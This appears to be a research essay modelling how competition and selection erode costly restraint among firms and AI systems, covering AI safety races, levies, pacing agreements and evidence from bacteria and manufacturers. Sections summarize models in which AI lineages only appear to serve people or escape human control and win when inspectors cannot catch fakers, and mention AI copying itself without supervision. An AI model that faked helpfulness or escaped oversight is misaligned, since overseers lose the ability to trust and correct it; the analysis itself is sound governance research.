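A company might keep its technology to itself more easily than a country could, since it can coordinate its own trades. Forethought considers a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital. That capital would have to double every month to exceed, within nine months, the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Forethought thinks this is unlikely but possible, and a competitor might catch up before the nine months end.

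A β near 1 therefore seems the best assumption for AI firms that trade and copy each other, though returns could increase while a leader keeps its methods secret. Even a short lead would matter. If β were 2 for only three doublings, a 5% cost would lower the odds from 1 to 0.74. With constant returns, the same drop would take nearly nine doublings.

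## Competition for a fixed pool of resources

Once firms use all of a resource they need, such as energy, land or metal, one firm can expand only if another uses less. This could happen at Earth's physical limits or at a lower limit that governments set, such as a cap on total energy use at a level people can live with. While the economy is growing, a restrained firm gets larger even as its share falls. Once the resource is fully used, a falling share means that the firm itself shrinks, along with its spending on habitability.

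### A firm that shrinks

Let y be the new capital that one unit of capital can build in a year if its owner reinvests everything. As firms crowd the resource, y falls, because each machine gets less energy or poorer ore. Let b be the turnover rate, the fraction of capital that firms must replace each year. The rival's size U and the restrained firm's size R then change by

rival: U' = (y − b)U

restrained firm: R' = [(1 − c)y − b]R

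While the resource is plentiful, y is well above b and both firms grow. Their growth pushes y down until the rival can only just replace what it loses, which means that y = b. Putting this into the restrained firm's equation gives

R' = [(1 − c)b − b]R = −bcR

so the restrained firm shrinks at the rate bc, and its half-life is 0.693/(bc). With a cost of 1% and yearly turnover, that is 0.693/0.01 = 69 years. With monthly turnover b is 12 a year, and the half-life is 0.693/0.12 = 5.8 years.

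Each time its capital wears out, the firm replaces only 99% of it, and the rival takes the remaining 1%. If the firm starts with 100 machines, it has 50 after 69 years, 25 after 139 and one after about 460.

| Restraint cost | Half-life at 15% turnover a year | At yearly turnover | At monthly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,620 years | 693 years | 58 years |
| 1% | 462 years | 69 years | 5.8 years |
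| 5% | 92 years | 14 years | 1.2 years |
| 10% | 46 years | 6.9 years | 7 months |

These half-lives apply when the rival already holds nearly all of the pool. If the two firms start equal, the restrained firm at first shrinks about half as fast, because its rival holds only half the pool. The ratio of its share to its rival's falls at a rate of almost exactly bc from the start. With yearly turnover and a 1% cost, the restrained firm's share falls from 50% to 33% in 69 years and to 10% in 220 years.

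The process can do more harm than the 15% column suggests, because the harm depends on how often the resource can change hands. That column is close to the rate at which American equipment wears out today. But if firms rent computers by the month and the highest bidder gets them, a firm with 1% less to spend can lose a little of its computing power every month, even though the machines last for years.

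Biologists have long studied the same process in a chemostat, a tank with a steady inflow of food and an outflow that removes a fixed fraction of the microbes. *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (2017) defines each species' break-even concentration as the food level at which it grows as fast as the outflow removes it. Only the species with the lowest break-even concentration survives. The restrained firm breaks even at y = b/(1 − c), which for a 1% cost is about 1% above the rival's level, and the rival keeps expanding until y is too low for the restrained firm to break even.

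*Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* (2022) describes how the weaker species stops growing first, the stronger one keeps adding to the total, and the weaker one then declines to extinction. As its title indicates, periodic changes in the environment can let both survive. Such changes could save a firm only if it had the advantage at least some of the time. A firm that differs from its rival only in paying a restraint cost never does, because its growth rate is lower by cy whatever the value of y.

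### Selection without a last round

In a growing economy, a 1% cost halves the odds once every 100 doublings of the rival. The sunlight reaching Earth allows only about 13 doublings, which would leave the firm with 48% of the economy. In a full economy, the odds halve once every 69 replacements. Replacing a machine doesn't require a larger energy supply, only the same supply for another year, so only time limits the number of replacements. After 1,000 years of yearly replacement, a 1% cost has multiplied the odds by e^(−10), or about 1/22,000.

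Very small costs are also fatal eventually, but this can take a long time. Yudkowsky put the cost of leaving Earth its sunlight at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. A firm with that cost would have a half-life of 1.5 billion years with yearly turnover, or about 130 million years with monthly turnover, and over such periods almost any other factor would matter more.

A fixed bill is the mildest kind of cost for a growing firm but the harshest for a firm in a full economy. Suppose such a firm pays a yearly sum equal to 1% of its initial output to keep a nature reserve. With yearly turnover, it loses 1% of its initial capital each year because it has no growth to cover the bill. It loses half its capital after 50 years and all of it after 100. A firm that paid 1% of its current output would still have 37% of its capital after 100 years.

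As in a growing economy, the restrained firm can still hold its ground if its rival pays out enough to its owners.

### Damage that every firm shares

It may seem that a rival that ruins Earth must eventually suffer for it. Suppose the damage lowers every firm's growth rate by d a year:

rival's growth rate: y − b − d

restrained firm's growth rate: (1 − c)y − b − d

The average growth rate also falls by d. The replicator equation uses only the difference between a firm's own growth rate and the average, so d cancels:

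own growth rate − average growth rate = −cy(1 − x)

If the rival would grow at 10% a year and the restrained firm at 9.5%, damage that cuts both rates by 8 percentage points leaves them at 2% and 1.5%. A cut of 11 points makes the firms shrink by 1% and 1.5% a year. The restrained firm loses share equally fast in all three cases.

In a full economy, shared damage can even hurt the restrained firm more than its rivals. If storms destroy a fraction d of everybody's capital each year, firms have to replace a fraction b + d instead of b, and the restrained firm shrinks at a rate of c(b + d). With a 1% cost and 10% wear, storms that destroy another 10% a year cut its half-life from 693 years to 347.

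The risk of a disaster that destroys every firm doesn't change the ratio of two firms' expected sizes, since it multiplies both by the same chance of survival. Disasters also affect every firm in models of competition between AI developers. In an influential 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a disaster reduces every firm's payoff to zero, but each firm still has an incentive to cut safety because this raises its chance of winning. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the US and China are speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe, and models their rivalry as a game in which each tries to move first.

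The cancellation depends on competitors suffering equal damage. Another version of Tan's paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), accepts that competitors probably differ in their exposure. Damage to habitability could easily favour the wrong side, since foul air harms a firm that employs or feeds people more than one that consists of machines.

### Selling on price

How quickly a firm loses sales when its costs rise depends on what it sells. Suppose two firms sell an identical product, such as steel, and buyers always choose the cheaper one. If the rival can make a unit for $1.00 and the restrained firm for $1.01, the rival can charge just under $1.01 and take the whole market once it has the capacity to serve it. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* gives the example of a company that could switch to a less dangerous pesticide.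 If it did, its costs would rise, customers would go to a seller who used the cheaper pesticide, and nobody would be better off.

When products differ, many buyers stay with the one they prefer. A simple way to model this is to let E be the percentage by which a firm's sales fall, relative to its rival's, when its price rises by 1%. Then

odds of sales = (restrained firm's price/rival's price)^(−E)

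If the two firms would sell equal amounts at equal prices, the restrained firm's share of sales is as follows.

| Price difference | E = 5 | E = 20 | E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 45% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 27% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 38% | 13% | less than 0.01% |

The firm suffers this loss once, unless its rival uses the extra profit to expand. The firm could also keep its price down and accept less profit. If a product costs $1.00 to make, a restraint cost of one cent takes only 4% of the profit when the product sells for $1.25, but all of it when the product sells for $1.01.

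AI could make buyers more sensitive to price. AI Impacts argues that companies now have some room to treat their workers well because shoppers lack the attention to compare exact prices, and that better comparison tools could change this. Companies like those in Critch's Production Web would presumably already use such tools to buy from each other. But AI Impacts knows of no case in which such pressures have threatened humanity, and suggests that AI might relieve some of them.

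### Races between safe and unsafe developers

In some markets the faster firm wins a prize that its rivals can't share. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race to dominate some field of AI. SAFE players pay for precautions and advance one step per round. UNSAFE players skip them and advance v steps, where v is greater than 1. Each round brings some income, which the players split in proportion to speed, and the first to finish takes a much larger prize. UNSAFE players run a risk q of a setback in which they lose everything they have gained. Players tend to copy whoever does better.

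*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) adapts this race for language models, with v = 1.5, and gives the income from a single round:

| | Against a SAFE player | Against an UNSAFE player |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE player receives | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| UNSAFE player receives | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A player earns more in each round by playing UNSAFE, whatever the other player does. Two UNSAFE players also earn more than two SAFE ones, so the risk of a setback is the only reason not to cut corners.

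When the finish is close, the prize matters far more than this income. Call the prize per round of a safe race 1. Two SAFE players get 1/2 each. Two UNSAFE players finish v times as fast but may lose everything, so each gets (1 − q)v/2. Safety is better for both when

1/2 > (1 − q)v/2, or q > 1 − 1/v

which is a risk above 33% for v = 1.5. An UNSAFE player who races against a SAFE one gets the whole prize, (1 − q)v, and the SAFE player gets nothing. Copying favours safety only if a SAFE player does better on average against an even mix of the two types:

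1/2 + 0 > (1 − q)v + (1 − q)v/2, or q > 1 − 1/(3v)

For v = 1.5, this requires a risk above 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, both players would be better off if both were safe, yet UNSAFE players take over. Adding more racers widens this range, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one UNSAFE player, who then wins.

When the end of the race is very far away, income from each round matters more than the prize, and safe players take over if setbacks or detection are likely enough. A full economy with no final prize resembles this slower contest. But in the basic model setbacks fall on the player who cut corners, whereas a ruined Earth might not harm an unrestrained rival. When Han and colleagues made all the players share the setbacks, the short race's results did not change, but in the long race unsafe development became more attractive to individual players.

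Social welfare in the model also includes only the players' own benefits, which leaves out people who breathe the air around the factories. Han and colleagues recommend against regulation when the risk is below 33%, but those people might reasonably disagree.

### When firms choose how much to spend

So far each firm's restraint cost has been fixed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, but has less left to prevent a disaster. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

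When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains when one of them reaches AGI. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well race and hope to win. This is the same as the shared-damage result, except that here the firms know the risk they are taking.

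The number of firms also determines whether extra money reduces risk. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also pay for enough extra safety to lower the risk. According to the study, a firm can sometimes slow its rivals by convincingly committing to a slower pace itself.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, expects restraint by a single firm to achieve less than a common rule. In his model, three labs start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Each lab wants to be first and takes account of only a third of the danger its own speed adds. Without a common rule, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend it to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. If one lab alone adopts the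 slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but not to that pace. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of a common rule than of the actual danger.

In both models, restraint can disappear without any firm losing share, because identical firms all speed up together.

### How imitation speeds up the loss

Copying can eliminate restraint much sooner than growth does. Suppose each firm compares itself with a randomly chosen firm m times a year. When a restrained firm and an unrestrained one meet in this way, let P be the chance that the restrained firm copies its rival, and 1 − P the chance of copying in the other direction. If x is the fraction of firms that are restrained, then

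dx/dt = −m(2P − 1) × x(1 − x)

This is the replicator equation with m(2P − 1) in place of gc. If firms compare results every quarter and P is 0.6, the odds fall at 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 a year and halve in about ten months. If the cost were 1% and the rival doubled every year, growth alone would take 100 years to halve them. If restrained firms always copied unrestrained ones, and unrestrained firms never copied restrained ones, restraint would fall from 50% of firms to under 2% within a year.

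A firm can drop a policy in an afternoon, but doubling its factories takes much longer. Managers may also copy whichever firm did better, regardless of the margin, so a small difference in profit can cause a large change in behaviour. Random variation in profits offers some protection, because a 1% cost is hard to see when profits vary by 20%. If P is only 0.505, the odds take 17 years to halve, which is still faster than the economy grows.

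Some firms would drop restraint before they had lost anything. Han and colleagues include a conditional player who starts SAFE and then copies the other player's last move. These players stay SAFE with each other but switch to UNSAFE after one round with an UNSAFE player. Adding them doesn't change the conditions under which safety survives in the short race. Copying could also spread restraint if restrained firms visibly did better.

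### Conditions that could stop the competition

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, and over thousands of years they displaced nearly everybody else. He argues that it is hard to see how humanity could avoid such a future without a world government, strong coordination between states or other actors, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

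A world government could ban the practices that give unrestrained competitors their advantage. It might form by agreement or conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to 15%, and that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. But no state has ruled the whole world, and one that did could become a tyranny with no outside rival to expose or replace it. It would also have to last, since selection would resume if it broke up.

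Coordination doesn't always need a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit licences and rotate through numbered fishing spots, and they enforced the rules themselves. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Agreements fail when parties hide their strength or can't commit to keeping their word. Assadi thinks machines that enforce treaties might help, but cites a contest in which programmers wrote harmless-looking code that would let a country cheat on nuclear inspections. Agreements can also leave out what matters. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Gan points out that it provides for safety audits and doesn't limit speed.

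*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two firms can stop without an enforcer. In its model, a firm gains from continuing development as long as its profits grow by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk of disaster. If another year of development adds 10% to profits and the yearly risk is 4%, the firm continues. Once the risk exceeds 10%, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too. When each firm sees immediately what the other does, neither continues past this point. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, and they always do if each has little trust that the other is rational. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that at intermediate levels of danger, firms may either race or hold back together.

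These models give reason for hope about dangers that would destroy the firms themselves. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the danger comes from developing a technology and ends when development stops. But factories that poison the air do so for as long as they run, and if their owners are machines, people's deaths might not reduce profits.

A restrained firm with a strong defensive advantage wouldn't need anybody's cooperation. Suppose it owns land that no rival can take, where capital yields 50% a year and wears out at 10%. It needs only a fifth of its output for replacement, so it could spend the other four-fifths on habitability indefinitely without shrinking. The fixed-pool model leaves this out by assuming that resources go to whoever can expand into them. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders, whom farmers couldn't reach before ocean navigation improved. He suggests that the distances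 of space might offer similar protection, though nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence. A firm on Earth would also need protection against pollution that drifts in.

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have also failed. He gives no numbers of his own. Someone who put each at 70% would get 34%, before allowing for the chance that humanity dies out first. The bound also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail.

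An obvious objection is that modern societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as strict limits on nuclear power, and competition hasn't removed them. Assadi replies that this freedom may be temporary. People are now far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too quickly for selection to favour one set of institutions before conditions change again. Both protections weaken if growth and invention slow down, and selection has the most time to work in a full economy with stable technology.

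The conditions can also help when they hold only partly. Suppose an agreement imposes the same 1% cost on every firm in nine years out of ten and lapses in the tenth. The restrained firm then loses share only during the lapses, and with yearly turnover the half-life of its share rises from 69 years to 693.

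## When restraint is rewarded or its absence penalised

A restrained firm pays the whole cost of protecting habitability, and its rival gets any benefit for free. Customers or governments could change this by paying firms that show restraint or charging those that don't. Lo and Zhao calculate how large and how well aimed such payments must be. Their model is about AI systems that serve people, but its main condition also applies to firms that protect the planet.

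### How the model works

The model follows lineages of AI systems, such as all the copies of one model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts between three months and a year. A fraction f of a lineage's copies each use a fraction c of their resources on a service to humans, such as public health work, while the others put all their resources into making more copies. Here, c corresponds to the restraint cost.

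In a normal generation, a selfish copy produces m new copies and a helpful one produces m(1 − c). With probability p, a shock such as a software fault or power failure instead hits the whole lineage at once. Some lineages can partly repair themselves. Humans also restore some copies and try to choose the helpful ones. Targeting accuracy is the chance that a helpful copy receives this support, and a selfish copy receives it with the remaining probability. With 90% accuracy, humans support 90% of helpful copies and 10% of selfish ones, so the difference, r, is 0.8. If humans choose at random, r is zero.

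Growth compounds, so a lineage's long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of its growth factor:

long-run growth = p × log(factor in a shock) + (1 − p) × log(factor in a normal generation)

A plain average of the growth factors would be misleading. For example, a lineage that doubles in one generation and shrinks to a quarter of that size in the next has an average factor of 1.125, but it ends up at half its original size.

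### Helpfulness without a reward

Suppose humans restore copies at random and offer no other reward. Helpful copies then do no better than selfish ones after a shock, and they fall behind by a factor of 1 − c in every normal generation. Lo and Zhao take a cost of 5% and 50 AI generations per human generation. If shocks are rare, a fully helpful lineage shrinks relative to a selfish one by

0.95^50 = 0.077

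From an equal start, its share falls from 50% to about 7% within 25 to 30 years.

The number of new copies, m, cancels out, so the result is the same whether or not the population grows. But if the selfish lineage doubled every generation, it would grow by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. To stay within the sunlight reaching Earth, it would have to start by using no more than about 150 watts, less than a single AI server uses. On Earth the figure must therefore describe turnover, with new copies mostly replacing old ones.

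The loss is also larger than the formula for growing firms gives. Under that formula, a 5% cost over 50 doublings lowers a firm's odds to 2^(−2.5), or 0.18. The firm keeps its old machines, and the cost reduces only what it can add to them. Lo and Zhao's model replaces every copy in every generation, so the cost applies to the whole population each time.

### Rewards and insurance

Humans can also reward copies in normal generations, for example with extra chips or data. Let B be the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally earns. Since some rewards go to selfish copies by mistake, a helpful copy gains only rB more than a selfish one. If

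rB ≥ c

the reward covers the cost, and selection favours a lineage whose copies are all helpful. For a 5% cost, the reward must be at least 5% with perfect targeting, 6.25% with 90% accuracy and 25% with 60% accuracy.

Helpfulness can survive without this reward if it works as insurance. Suppose p = 0.05, c = 0.10, targeting is perfect, and lineages can't repair themselves. Twenty generations then contain one shock on average. Suppose also that selfish copies exactly replace themselves in normal generations and that humans restore every helpful copy after the shock. Three lineages that start at size 1 then end up as follows.

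| Helpful copies | Size after 19 normal generations | Size after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| All | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The selfish lineage is the largest until the shock destroys it. The mixed lineage ends up largest because it gives up half as much to protect itself against the shock and still has copies that humans will restore.

To find the best mix, maximise the part of the growth rate that depends on f:

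p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), so f = p/c, which is one half with these numbers. The ratio p/c is also the largest share of helpful copies that human restoration can sustain by itself, so if shocks came in only 1% of generations, at most a tenth of the copies would be helpful.

A lineage can insure itself this way only if its copies act independently. When they all do the same thing in each generation, selection favours either complete helpfulness or none.

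### Self-repair and poor targeting

Both self-repair and mistakes in targeting make the insurance less valuable. Let k be a lineage's own repair capacity as a fraction of what humans provide. Without rewards in normal generations, the favoured share of helpful copies is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − accuracy)/r − (1 − p)k/r

or zero if this is negative. With p = 0.05 and c = 0.10, it gives these shares:

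| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | k = 20% | k = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Helpfulness disappears once lineages can do 53% as much repair as humans, even if humans never make a mistake. Lineages with no self-repair still lose helpfulness if humans are right less than 74% of the time.

Lineages can also spend resources on improving their own repair. As soon as this protects them more than spending the same amount on helping people, the favoured share drops straight to zero. Population growth can have a similar effect. If humans can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy in a larger population gets less help, and even a modest ability to self-repair matters more. The people who check which systems are helpful use their own resources to do it, but everybody benefits, so each person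 has a reason to leave the checking to others.

Some helpfulness may survive but be too little to keep humans alive. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of plausible values, assuming no self-repair, and enough helpfulness survived in only 2.4% of them. A reward of 20% in normal generations raised this to 36%. More favourable assumptions about shocks, accuracy, cost and human needs together raised it to 99.7%. The ranges were only illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival.

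The adjustment can be very slow. In simulations where humans first controlled which AI systems could spread and then stopped, at least 87% of behaviour remained helpful on average over the next human generation, even though the favoured shares were only 20% to 48%. Getting within five percentage points of those shares typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,350 years, so people living through the decline could easily mistake it for stability. The decline was much slower than the earlier fall to 0.077 because humans still preferred to restore helpful copies, so lineages with slightly different mixes of behaviour grew at nearly the same rate.

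Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody has good estimates of how often shared failures would occur or how accurately humans would respond. Most of the results also assume AI behaviour reaches the favoured mix immediately, but in the simulations it does not. The model leaves out AI systems that understand how humans select them and plan around that selection.

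### A levy on unrestrained firms

For firms, a government could charge the unrestrained rival instead of rewarding the restrained firm. Suppose it takes a fraction L of the rival's output. If both firms reinvest everything they have left, they grow at

restrained firm: (1 − c)A

rival: (1 − L)A

where A is again the yearly output of one unit of capital. The growth rates are equal when L = c, so a 5% restraint cost requires a 5% levy. A 3% levy would slow the restrained firm's loss of share but not stop it. To offset the cost of refusing fossil fuel, which could be 14% to 43%, the levy would have to be equally large.

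The government could set a lower levy if it gave the money to restrained firms. Let x be their share of output. The levy raises L(1 − x) from each unit of total output, which adds L(1 − x)/x to each unit of the restrained firms' output. They keep up when

1 − c + L(1 − x)/x = 1 − L

which simplifies to L = cx. If restrained firms hold half the economy, a levy of 2.5% offsets a 5% cost. The rate has to rise as restrained firms gain share, because fewer firms pay the levy and more receive the money.

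Like a restraint cost, a levy affects growth only if the firm doesn't take it out of its owners' payments.

Even a levy that holds shares steady may do little to keep Earth habitable. In the earlier example, unrestrained firms with 10% of the economy reached Earth's ceiling after ten doublings. A 5% levy would slow their growth by 5%, so they would reach the ceiling about half a doubling time later. To prevent the damage, the government would have to forbid it or make it unprofitable.

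### Gaps in enforcement

Suppose the government collects the levy from a fraction q of unrestrained output each year and wrongly charges a fraction e of restrained output. The two firms then keep pace when

(q − e)L = c

This is Lo and Zhao's condition for rewards, with q − e in place of r and L in place of B. When restraint costs 5%, the levy must be 6.25% if the government catches 90% and wrongly charges 10%, or 10% if it catches half and makes no wrongful charges. If it catches less than 5%, even taking all the output it finds isn't enough.

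A rare, heavy fine on an unrestrained rival can also offset the cost of restraint. A fine that halves a firm's capital sets it back by one doubling. If the rival has a 5% chance of such a fine during each doubling, it loses one doubling in twenty on average, as much as it would lose from a 5% restraint cost.

These averages apply only when every rival is equally likely to pay. Suppose restrained firms hold 50% of the economy, unrestrained firms that pay a 5% levy hold 40%, and unrestrained firms in a country without the levy hold 10%. After 13 doublings, the untaxed firms' share is still only 15%. In a full economy with yearly turnover, their share would reach 94% within a century. A permanent haven from the levy is therefore far more dangerous than inspections that miss a different tenth of firms each year.

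Raising the penalty can backfire if firms can cheat. Lo and Zhao compare AI lineages that serve people, lineages that only appear to, and lineages that escape human control. In their example, serving costs 10%, faking it 15% and escaping 20%, and inspectors misjudge a tenth of the lineages that neither fake nor escape. The lineages that serve people win when the penalty takes between 12% and 56% of a lineage's new copies. A penalty of 90% favours the fakers, because inspectors sometimes punish an honest lineage by mistake but never catch a faker. If faking costs less than serving, no penalty lets the honest lineages win. The same would be true of a firm that could forge its water tests for less than it costs to clean the water.

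### Customers as a source of selection

Customers can reward restraint without a government. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* that buying an AI model helps it reproduce, because the sale helps its maker fund a successor. He expects consumers to select for usefulness and sycophancy, while armies might select for skill at killing and following orders. Cowen considers these pressures relatively benign overall and worries more about evil or mistaken people giving the orders. He suggests a large consumer market could act as a counterweight.

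Consumers mostly reward what pleases them, though, and the people harmed by a polluting factory may never buy its products. For customers to cover a restraint cost, those who care about it must pay a premium of

c/(fraction of sales that goes to them)

If restraint costs a firm 5%, customers who want it must pay a 10% premium to offset the cost when they account for half of sales. If they account for 1%, the premium is 500%, so they pay six times the ordinary price. Human customers in Critch's Production Web would make up a small share of sales, so they would have very little influence unless they were extraordinarily generous.

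### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply to AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection would make competing AIs selfish and hungry for power. They accept that AI systems meet the basic conditions for natural selection, but argue that the results depend on who controls reproduction. Breeders kill dogs that attack people or keep them from breeding. This selection is as harsh as any in the wild, but it has made many breeds meek. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release.

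Competition needn't undermine this control. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete on safety, and that the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich credit customers' wishes, regulation and liability laws for this safety, but accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and its makers understand it less well.

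Air passengers have an obvious reason to prefer a safe airline, but a company buying steel has much less reason to care about air pollution around the steelworks. Domestication protects habitability only if the people who select the AIs want it to. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed its AI to be lethal.

They also agree with Hendrycks that AI would be a grave danger if it "goes feral", meaning that it copies itself without human supervision and competes for computing time and money. A Production Web that no longer needs human customers or managers would come close to this.

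In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry still considers the evolutionary argument stronger than the more common claim that any intelligent agent would seek power to reach its goals.

Human control may also weaken on its own. Lo and Zhao consider people who can either rely on AI or keep the skills to manage without it. If keeping those skills costs 30% and AI fails badly once in ten human generations, selection favours keeping them only a third of the time (0.1/0.3). More reliable AI would lower that fraction further and weaken people's ability to penalise AI that doesn't serve them.

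### Firms that slow down together

Firms could also restrain themselves if a disaster would cost them enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction z of full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of α a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of β.

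If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the pace of safety research, profits grow at only z(α − β), but without the risk. When the yearly risk is constant, they do better by racing if

risk < (1 − z)(α − β)

A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more by slowing down, because it also falls behind its rival. It prefers to race unless the risk exceeds (1 − z)α.

Suppose α is 20%, β is 10% and safety research moves at half speed. The two thresholds are then 5% and 10% a year. Below 5%, the firms can't sustain a slower pace. Between 5% and 10%, they may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 10%, slowing down together remains stable but racing together does not. If the leader isn't too far ahead of safety research, it can pause while the other firm catches up, and then both advance at the safe pace.

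Secrecy makes this harder at intermediate levels of risk. A firm that hides its progress until it releases a product can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Third-party evaluators working inside the companies could reveal that progress sooner.

The firms hold back only because the disaster would end their profits, but a ruined Earth might not end them. If the damage cost the firms a tenth of their profits, it would deter them at most about a tenth as much as losing all of them. A levy or fine on damage could make up some of the difference.

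AI companies have begun to discuss slowing down together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a common pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development on 12 September.

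Such an agreement might be illegal in the US. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat it as a deal between competitors to limit output or slow innovation, which antitrust law restricts. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so the companies may need government involvement, and perhaps a new law, before they can safely agree to slow down.

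## Tests against real firms and populations

The replicator equation predicts that even a small restraint cost will reduce a firm's share. Small disadvantages do have this effect among competing laboratory bacteria, but the link between efficiency and growth is much weaker among manufacturers in Europe and North America.

### Bacteria that carry a cost

The gut bacterium *E. coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but only if it makes a set of proteins called Lac. Making them uses up resources that the cell could have put into growing. Dekel and Alon (2005), in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, measured how much this slowed growth, and how much the proteins helped when lactose was present. *Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression*, a later study of the same proteins, gives the relationship as

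growth rate = basic rate − cost of the proteins + benefit from lactose

The growth that cells lose by making the protein and the growth they gain from it both rise with the amount of protein, and the gain also depends on the lactose level. From their measurements, Dekel and Alon predicted the amount of protein that would make cells grow fastest at each lactose level. They then let bacteria evolve at several of these levels by serial dilution, repeatedly moving a small sample of each culture into fresh food and letting it grow back. Within a few hundred generations, the cells were making the predicted amounts.

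Without lactose, the proteins slow growth and bring no benefit, like restraint that nobody rewards. According to *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression*, a useless but harmless protein slows growth by about one to two times its share of the cell's protein. If it makes up 1% of the protein, growth slows by 1% to 2%, and the ratio of cells that make it to cells that don't halves every 50 to 100 generations. A culture diluted a hundredfold each day doubles 6.6 times a day (log₂ 100), so each halving takes between 8 and 15 days.

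By the same formula, evolution can remove a cost in a few hundred generations. Suppose one cell in a million has a mutation that removes a 5% cost. For its descendants to equal the other cells in number, their ratio to those cells has to double about 20 times, which takes 20/0.05 = 400 generations.

Bacteria fit the formula so well because they meet most of its assumptions. A cell turns nearly everything it has into more cells and has no owners to pay. Researchers control the conditions and can compare strains that differ in only one trait. Dilution also removes the limit on the number of doublings, because researchers repeatedly throw away most of the cells and give the rest fresh food. Without dilution, 400 doublings would multiply a culture by about 10^120.

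Large populations also keep chance from hiding small differences. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* puts the effective population of bacterial species at one to ten million, large enough in theory for an advantage of one part per million to prevail eventually. A strain with that advantage would need a million generations to double its odds, or more than 400 years with a hundredfold dilution every day, so the claim rests on theory.

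Dekel and Alon's experiment is a more direct test of where evolution ends up than of how the shares change along the way. It also shows that a burdensome trait can survive if its benefits outweigh the burden, as they do when cells have enough lactose to benefit from making the proteins. Cells can also adjust production to the amount of lactose around them, much as a factory might run its filters only on inspection days.

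### Do more productive firms grow faster?

Economists can't usually observe two firms that differ in only one cost, so they ask whether more productive firms grow faster than others in their industry. They often measure productivity as value added per worker. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) used data on 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the US, mostly from 2000 to 2007. Productivity varied widely among these firms. In Britain, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as one the same distance below.

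In a typical industry, productivity explained only 19% of the variation in sales growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the US and 14% in Britain. These figures probably overstate productivity's influence, because other advantages, such as research spending, tend to raise both productivity and growth.

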